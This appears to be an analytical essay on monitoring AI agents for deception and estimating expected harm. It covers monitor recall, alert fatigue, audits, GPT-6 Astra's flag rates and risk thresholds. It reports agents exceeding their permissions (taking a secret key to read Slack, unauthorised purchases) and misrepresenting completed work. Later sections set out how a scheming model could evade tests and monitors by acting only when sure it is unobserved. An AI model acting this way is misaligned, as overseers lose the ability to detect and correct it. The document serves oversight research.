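*AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on agents that falsified or concealed their results. The researchers replayed the work of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and looked for signs of deception in that model's internal activity. The falsification probe scored 0.979 on an accuracy index, close to perfect. When set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification, but at 1% it caught only 18.9%. The index averages performance over all cutoffs, most of which produce too many false alarms to be usable.

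Suppose that one run in 10,000 is deceptive and that the probe flags 1% of harmless runs. With 18.9% recall, about one flag in 530 would be correct. A reviewer who read 36 flags a day would see a deceptive run about once every 15 working days.

The results could be worse than they look, because the 1% false-alarm rate is per turn, while the 18.9% is the share of deceptive runs caught. If a harmless run has 20 turns and false alarms occur independently, the probe would flag 18% of harmless runs. That is almost the same as the share of deceptive runs it catches, so a flag would barely help reviewers tell the two apart. False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would lower the 18%, but treating the 1% as a rate per run would still badly underestimate the workload.

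*Telling FIBS* (2026) compared probes with monitors that read an agent's transcript, both set to a 1% false-positive rate. On each agent, the best probe flagged more of the steps taken after sabotage began than a monitor built on the model Kimi K3 did. The gap was largest for one version of Qwen3.5, at 25 to 28 percentage points. The two kinds of detector had closer scores on the accuracy index. For a developer who can tolerate few false alarms, recall at the intended cutoff is more useful than that index.

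### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to take warnings less seriously after a long series of false ones. It lowers the recall of the whole system, which is a product:

system recall = share of runs monitored × monitor's recall × reviewers' recall

If the monitor reads every run and catches 97.6% of serious cases, but tired reviewers dismiss a fifth of the genuine flags, the system as a whole catches 78% of serious cases. The monitor itself can also fall short. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, reported several weaknesses after a three-week outside test of the system as it stood in July.

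Reviewer fatigue could do the most damage with severity 4 flags. According to OpenAI, by September 2026 that level had appeared only in synthetic tests and as a false alarm. Reviewers who know this have good reason to expect the next severity 4 flag from real traffic to be false too. If they read it less carefully, they may dismiss the first genuine one.

Time pressure has a similar effect. If the number of flags sent to 28 reviewers rose from 1,000 to 6,300 a day, they would have about a minute and a half for each flag instead of ten minutes. They could still close every case, so the number of cases closed would be a poor measure of how well they reviewed them.

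### Staged review, audits and planted cases

A developer can reduce reviewers' workload by running automated checks that use little compute before those that use more. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers, in order: probes of the model's internal activity, a model that reviews the transcript, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. People then respond.

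As with confirmatory drug tests, later stages can remove false alarms but cannot recover a case that an earlier stage dropped. If a case had to pass all four layers to reach a person, and each layer independently caught 97.6% of serious cases, together they would catch 91%. The early layers therefore need high recall, even if they raise many false alarms. An investigating agent may be able to clear some of these by checking whether the user gave permission.

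*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) uses the same arrangement in training. A lie detector sends the responses it flags to a more careful and more expensive reviewer, so each false positive wastes that reviewer's time. The study also reports the share of all responses that are both deceptive and unflagged. It could be useful for developers to publish this figure for monitors in deployment, because it falls only if the model deceives less or the monitor catches more of the deception.

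OpenAI passes some of the review to users. Its monitor for outside use of GPT-6 Astra can pause a conversation when it detects a potentially serious problem. In some products, the user then sees an explanation and decides whether the agent may continue. Users know what they asked for, so they are well placed to recognise a false alarm about whether the agent had permission. But they may also be in a hurry and approve something a trained reviewer would have stopped.

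None of these measures shows how many cases the first layer missed. Estimating that number requires checking unflagged runs, and a small random sample is of little use. If the monitor's recall is 69%, about 450 serious cases a day go unflagged among 10 million runs. A random audit of 1,000 runs would have a 4% chance of finding at least one. If the auditors found none, they could conclude from the rule of three, with 95% confidence, only that the monitor was missing fewer than 30,000 cases a day.

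Auditing runs just below the threshold is far more productive. OpenAI's figures for borderline transcripts imply that when the monitor does not grade one as severity 3, it grades it as 2 about 94% of the time. If 1% of all runs received severity 2 (an invented figure), those 100,000 runs would contain about 420 of the 450 missed cases, and an audit of 1,000 of them would find about four. The auditors would still need to sample runs graded 0 or 1, because these might include new kinds of misbehaviour.

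Planted cases measure the recall of both the monitor and the reviewers. Suppose a developer adds 50 known serious transcripts to every 1,000 flags, and the reviewers recognise 45 as serious. Their recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 97%, and they have only 5% more transcripts to review. The planted cases may also reduce alert fatigue, since reviewers would see genuine misbehaviour more often. As with blind samples in a drug laboratory, the method works only if reviewers can't tell which cases are planted, and it measures recall only for kinds of misbehaviour that somebody knew to plant.

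### GPT-6 Astra: fewer flags and less revealing reasoning

OpenAI monitored GPT-6 Astra more widely than earlier models. Inside the company, monitoring covers all of Astra's tool use, including in tests and training runs. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also extended monitoring to tool use by customers, which required significant computing power.

In the simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, the monitor flagged Astra at severity 3 or above in 34 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 73. That is 53% fewer (95% confidence interval about 30% to 69%), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Flags at severity 1 or 2 fell less, from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%, and flags for searching for credentials became more common. In one severity 3 case, Astra was asked by a user to investigate duplicate notifications and took a secret key from a running service, which it used to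 read Slack messages.

Fewer flags can mean better conduct or lower recall, and OpenAI found evidence of both. It tested how well monitors could answer questions about a model's behavior to which the researchers already knew the answers. In some tests, they gave the model a hint and asked the monitor whether the hint had affected the model's answer. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol, mainly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning that often left out the evidence they needed. Monitors that read everything, as the deployed one does, also did worse on Astra for most output lengths. Only monitors that read actions and final answers, without the reasoning, did better on Astra.

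These tests do not measure the monitor's recall on Astra's serious misbehaviour in coding tasks. The next table shows how much that recall matters, assuming a recall of 97.6% on Sol and no false alarms on either model.

| Monitor's recall on Astra | Serious cases in Astra's 54,218 tasks | Compared with Sol's 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | 35 | 53% fewer |
| 80% | 43 | 43% fewer |
| 60% | 57 | 24% fewer |
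| 45% | 76 | about the same |

Recall would have to fall by more than half for Astra to be no better than Sol. That is possible in principle, because removing a category from the earlier monitor's instructions reduced recall by about as much. But shorter reasoning probably has less effect on severity 3 cases, many of which involve visible actions such as deleting data or changing access rights. OpenAI found that highly destructive actions are often incriminating enough for a monitor to flag them without reading the reasoning.

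Astra also did better in tests that counted what agents did. In simulated workplaces with email, browsers and sales software, it caused unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for Sol. When both models had instructions on when to ask the user for approval, the figures were 3.0% and 8.0%. Astra probably seriously misbehaves less often than Sol, though the improvement may be smaller than 53%.

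The evidence is weaker for deception. Flags for deception and concealed uncertainty were among the severity 1 and 2 flags that became less common, but a monitor often needs the chain of thought to detect these behaviors. If Astra's chain of thought mentions uncertainty less often, the monitor will flag less concealed uncertainty even if Astra conceals just as much.

OpenAI says it relies mainly on training models to behave well, with monitoring as an additional layer. It also expects that if later models become harder to monitor at the same rate, it will soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

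OpenAI could estimate the monitor's recall on Astra directly by collecting runs in which it learned of a serious action from a source other than the monitor, such as a server log or a user's complaint. In 50 such runs, a monitor with 97.6% recall would miss about one, and a monitor with 45% recall would miss 27 or 28.

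## A worked estimate of expected harm

Most false claims by an AI model do no damage, because nobody relies on them or someone notices in time. Turning a count of deceptive acts into expected harm therefore takes three more factors:

expected harm = number of responses × deception rate × share that someone relies on × share not stopped in time × average damage

Regulators of medical devices reason in much the same way. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration considers how likely a device is to malfunction, how likely it is to harm a patient, and how many patients are exposed.

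Each factor applies only to the cases left after the previous one, so the average damage is the average over false claims that someone relied on and nobody stopped. This can differ greatly from the average over all false claims. Suppose 90% of false claims concern trivial tasks, where people rely on 10% of them at a cost of $1 each. The other 10% concern important tasks, where people rely on 60% of them at a cost of $51 each. Overall, people rely on 15% of false claims, and the average cost would be $6 if they relied on all of them. Multiplying 15% by $6 gives an expected cost of $0.90 per false claim, but the true figure is $3.15, because people rely more often on the claims that cost more.

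### A common minor act

In OpenAI's deployment study, Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 misrepresented completed work in 259 of every 100,000 responses. They did not measure what happened after those responses, so every other input in the table is an assumption. Each range extends one standard deviation either side of the estimate on a logarithmic scale, so the true value should fall inside it about two times in three. The range for the misrepresentation rate allows for grading mistakes and week-to-week changes.

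| Input | Middle value | Range | Factor either way | Share of total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses a day | 1 billion | 0.83–1.2 billion | 1.2 | 2% |
| Deception rate | 0.26% | 0.17–0.39% | 1.5 | 8% |
| Share relied on | 20% | 10–40% | 2 | 23% |
| Share not stopped in time | 50% | 33–75% | 1.5 | 8% |
| Average damage | $10 | $3.30–$30 | 3 | 59% |

At the middle values, the model makes 2.59 million false claims a day. People rely on 518,000 of them, and 259,000 of those are not stopped in time. At $10 of harm each, the total is $2.6 million a day, or about a quarter of a cent per response.

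The total would be $160,000 a day if every input were at the bottom of its range and $42 million if every input were at the top. The inputs are unlikely to be all too high or all too low. If their errors are independent, the logarithm of the combined uncertainty factor is the square root of the sum of the squared logarithms of the inputs' factors. This gives a factor of 4.2 either way, or $0.6 million to $10.8 million a day. The last column of the table gives each input's share of the sum of squares.

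The average damage is the largest source of uncertainty in this estimate. Knowing the deception rate exactly would reduce the combined uncertainty only from a factor of 4.2 to 3.9, whereas narrowing the damage estimate from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5 would reduce it to 2.7. With these inputs, a developer would learn more about harm by asking a few hundred users how much damage a false claim did them than by grading another million responses.

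### Acting in time

A monitor prevents harm only if someone acts on its flag before the damage occurs. Leaving aside users who notice the problem themselves:

share not stopped in time = 1 − (recall × share of flags acted on in time)

Suppose one monitor has 97.6% recall, but staff read its flags the next morning, when only 10% of the flagged harmful acts can still be stopped. About 90% of all harmful acts then go unstopped. Another monitor has only 60% recall but pauses the agent before each risky action, which is soon enough to stop 95% of the harmful acts it flags, so 43% go unstopped. The second monitor prevents almost six times as many harmful acts despite its much lower recall.

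The time available to prevent harm depends on the act. Nobody can take back a password sent to a stranger, but a company with backups may have weeks to restore a deleted file. In a chat, the user may act on a reply within seconds, so a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards prevents almost none of the harm. It can still help the developer correct the model, but that benefit belongs in next month's deception rate. Including it here as well would count it twice.

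### A rare severe act

Now suppose an agent secretly weakens the security of a company's software, and criminals use the weakness to steal customers' data. All the inputs to this estimate are invented.

| Input | Middle value | Range | Factor either way | Share of total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses a day | 1 billion | 0.83–1.2 billion | 1.2 | under 1% |
| Rate of such acts | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 100 million | 10 | 74% |
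| Share in which the company uses the code | 50% | 33–75% | 1.5 | 2% |
| Share not stopped in time | 20% | 10–40% | 2 | 7% |
| Average damage | $10 million | $3.3–30 million | 3 | 17% |

The middle values give one attempt a day and one theft every ten days, costing an average of $1 million a day. Dividing and multiplying that average by the combined factor of 14.6 gives a range of about $70,000 to $15 million a day.

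Here the rate accounts for most of the uncertainty, so better testing would be most useful in this case, but it is also least practical because rates this low are the hardest to measure. With these middle values, the severe act has less than half the expected harm of the minor one, but the ranking reverses when the calculation accounts for the uncertainty.

### Why uncertainty raises the expected harm

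The middle values are medians, but expected harm is a mean. Suppose the rate of the severe act is equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100 in 10 billion. The median is 10, but the mean is 37, because 100 is much further above 10 than 1 is below it.

The same thing happens with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. If the median is *m* and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is σ, then:

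mean = *m* × exp(σ² / 2)

An uncertainty of a factor of ten means σ is ln 10, or 2.30. Half its square is 2.65, and exp(2.65) is about 14, so the mean is about 14 times the median.

| Uncertainty (one standard deviation) | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Factor of 2 | 1.3 |
| Factor of 3 | 1.8 |
| Factor of 10 | 14 |
| Factor of 30 | 325 |

Applying this to every input raises the expected harm from the minor act to $7.2 million a day, 2.8 times its median. The expected harm from the severe act rises to $36 million a day, 36 times its median. The severe act now has five times the expected harm of the minor one, although its median is lower.

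A sceptic could object that an analyst who knows less gets a higher estimate this way. The objection has some force, because the mean depends heavily on a tail that nobody has observed. With a factor-of-ten uncertainty, 62% of the mean comes from the 2% chance that the rate is more than 100 times the median. But the median is no safer a guide, because it ignores how bad the worse half of the possibilities could be. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission faced this choice when it set safety goals for reactors in 1986. Its history of those goals, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, reports that it adopted mean estimates but warned that analysts still had to understand the uncertainties behind them.

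Because the tail contributes so much to the mean, even a crude upper bound is also useful. If testers could rule out rates more than 100 times the median, the mean would fall from 14 times the median to about 5.5 times. For the severe act, that means ruling out rates above one in 10 million. By the rule of three, 30 million responses without the act would rule out those rates with 95% confidence, provided the grader could recognise the act. At the reference volume, that is less than an hour of traffic.

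### Scattered errors or one burst

Copies of one model share the same flaws, so their failures can happen together. At the middle values, the severe act leads to about 37 thefts a year. If the thefts are independent, the number will fall between about 25 and 49 in 95% of years. If instead a faulty update causes 3,650 thefts in one year out of every hundred and none in the others, the expected number is the same but the risk is very different.

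In the second case, a clean record is weak evidence of safety, because ten clean years in a row have a 90% chance of happening anyway. Each theft would probably also do more damage in a burst, because security firms can help 37 companies over a year but not 3,650 in a week, so thefts would take longer to contain. An analyst who kept the damage at $10 million per theft would underestimate the expected harm even with the right expected number of thefts.

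Some people would also give a large disaster extra weight beyond its total harm. In 1980 an advisory committee proposed that the NRC do this for reactor accidents that kill many people quickly, using a "risk aversion" coefficient of 1.2. If the coefficient is applied as an exponent to each accident's death toll, one accident with 1,000 deaths counts as about 4,000 deaths, while 1,000 accidents with one death each still count as 1,000. Weighted the same way, a burst of 3,650 thefts would count about five times as much as 3,650 separate thefts. The NRC's final numerical objectives did not include this weighting. Whether to include it is a value judgement, and the committee itself regarded setting such criteria as mainly a social and political task.

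Severity weighting fails if the worst outcome is human extinction. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for advanced AI, notes that the severity would then seem infinite even if the probability were negligible. Every option with any chance of extinction would have the same infinite expected harm, so the calculation could not rank a careful release above a reckless one. The paper suggests a principle from British safety regulation, which requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". The principle gives a developer a reason to keep adding safeguards, but it doesn't settle whether to release a model whose risk is still too high after every practicable safeguard has been added.

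Shared flaws can also defeat backup systems. Suppose an aircraft has two control channels, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both channels fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. If just 1% of failures disable both channels, the rate is about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times higher. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, therefore tells manufacturers to consider multiple failures with a common cause. It also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable. An AI agent checked by a monitor built on the same model may go against the intent of that rule, because one blind spot could affect both.

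### Whether measured rates cover the worst harm

The calculation so far treats deception as happening at a certain rate, like the failure of a machine part. The main dispute about using rates to predict harm is whether this makes sense for a model that schemes.

Williams and colleagues argue for using rates measured on real use. These rates reflect the situations people bring to a model, and developers can check forecasts of them after release. The forecast for misrepresented work was 9% too high, an error much smaller than the uncertainty about damage. Nobody has tested theories about a model's hidden intentions in a comparable way. Even so, OpenAI presents the simulation as a complement to targeted tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail).

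*Deployment Awareness*, an essay on how a misaligned model could defeat tests, makes an opposing argument. A model that occasionally recognises that a situation is real, perhaps because the details would be too hard to fake, can behave well by default and deviate only when it is sure. It would pass every test without having to recognise any of them. More realistic tests would not catch it as long as some real situations remain impossible to imitate.

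A model like this would also deceive selectively, when it had something to gain, so its average deception rate would be a poor guide to the harm. Suppose that one response in a billion offers a chance to do $1 billion of damage, the others offer none, and the model deceives only when it has that chance. Its average deception rate is one in a billion, and the average damage at stake is $1 per response. Multiplying these by a billion responses a day gives an expected harm of $1 a day, but the true figure is $1 billion a day. The formula would be correct if it used the average damage per deceptive act, but nobody can estimate that from a sample of ordinary lies about unfinished work.

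The essay also describes a cruder strategy, in which the model misbehaves at random once in 10,000 interactions, rarely enough to have a good chance of passing 1,000 tests. Measuring rates is a good defence against this strategy, because OpenAI's sample of 700,000 real conversations would contain about 70 cases. If a model instead waited for a one-in-a-billion opportunity, there would be only a 0.07% chance that the sample contained a case.

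Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied how models reason about oversight, and their evidence supports both sides. They warn that a model might behave well only because it believes someone is watching. If a customer's data is sensitive, for example, the model might conclude that nobody is likely to keep a record, and misbehave. They add that developers build new tests from the misbehaviour they catch and train against it, which could favour models that misbehave only when unobserved.

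Their data on current models are more reassuring. Models rarely reasoned about oversight in real traffic, and none of the confirmed cases showed the awareness of being in deployment that the waiting strategy requires. But a model can have such thoughts without writing them down. *Deployment Awareness* argues that penalising visible signs of scheming can select for models that show none, even if no model plans to hide them.

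High volume makes things harder for the scheming model too. It has to pick the right moment from billions of situations, in separate conversations that usually share no memory. If it mistook an ordinary situation for an opportunity once in every million responses, it would act too early 1,000 times a day. Monitors would not catch every mistake, but a few clear cases could be enough for the developer to withdraw the model. A cautious model could wait for even clearer opportunities, but it would then miss most of its chances to act.

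The measured rates are therefore the best evidence of how often the minor act occurs, since the model gains little there from good timing and errors are frequent enough to count. We cannot use them to estimate how often the severe act occurs, and Williams and colleagues themselves call for investment in other methods for rare catastrophic failures.

### Means, motive and opportunity

One such method starts from what a model could do rather than how often it misbehaves. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk that AI agents inside a developer start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, organises the evidence as a detective might:

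- Means: what harmful actions could the agents take?
- Motive: might they attempt such actions?
- Opportunity: could an attempt succeed, given the safeguards?

These questions roughly match factors in the harm calculation. Motive corresponds to the deception rate, opportunity to the share of attempts not stopped in time, and means to the damage an attempt could do. In both approaches, the risk is small if any one factor is close to zero. The advantage of METR's approach is that a case for safety can rest on means alone. If agents lack the skill to get past a company's security, careful timing will not help them, and the case does not require knowing how often they would try. Its weakness is that a model might hide its skills during testing.

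The approach also has drawbacks. A finding that agents "plausibly" have a motive is not a probability, so an analyst cannot add it to the harm from common errors or compare it with a model's benefits. Any conclusion that relies on agents lacking the means also becomes outdated as models improve, so METR has good reason to plan to repeat the exercise periodically.

### How much risk is tolerable

Aviation has numerical limits for failures, and they become stricter as the consequences become worse. The FAA's guidance gives these approximate maximum probabilities for large aircraft:

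| Severity of the failure | Typical effect on people | Maximum probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure comes from dividing the accident target for a whole aircraft among its possible failures. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the target for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident in 10 million hours. If about 100 different failure conditions could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that total. Meeting the number is not enough, since the FAA generally also expects engineering judgement and evidence for the assumptions.

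In 1986, the NRC based its goals for nuclear plants on the risks people already face. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for an average person living within a mile of a plant. A similar 0.1% limit applies to cancer deaths among people within ten miles. The commission also proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation.

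AI has no equivalent. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major jurisdiction has publicly decided what failure rate is acceptable for high-risk AI. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers of the most advanced models mostly use capability thresholds instead, which specify what a model must be able to do before extra safeguards apply, but not how likely or severe the harm may be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one provider's framework 0% for expressing its risk tolerance as a quantified severity and probability.

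Some developers describe risk in words rather than numbers. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was "very low". METR's original review (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. Even with better evidence, readers could not tell whether "very low" meant one in a thousand or one in a million. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the lack of an accepted limit has allowed the logic of an arms race to take its place.

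Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that numerical risk limits keep a company from deciding what risk is acceptable after it already wants to release a model. They also note that AI risk estimates are unreliable and that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low ones. They recommend using risk limits to help choose capability thresholds, and relying mainly on those thresholds for decisions until the estimates improve. They regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set the risk limits.

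The harm calculation can also start from such a limit and be used to find the tolerable rate. Suppose society would tolerate one data theft a year of the kind in the severe example. With 365 billion responses a year, a 50% chance that the company uses the code and a 20% chance that nobody stops the theft in time, the tolerable rate is one in about 37 billion responses. The assumed rate of one in a billion is about 37 times too high. To demonstrate the lower rate by testing alone, a developer would need about 110 billion responses with no cases, or 110 days of traffic at the reference volume. Applying aviation's limit of one in a billion to each response would permit one catastrophe a day, because the reference volume is a billion responses a day.

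Such a limit would suit accidental failures better than scheming. When the NRC issued trial safety goals in 1983, it left out sabotage because it had no basis for measuring the risk, and said it would do everything necessary to keep that risk very low. A scheming model resembles a saboteur more than a faulty valve, because it can choose when to act. Safeguards against it would have to work without anyone knowing how often models scheme, for example by denying agents access to systems where one deceptive act could do irreversible damage.
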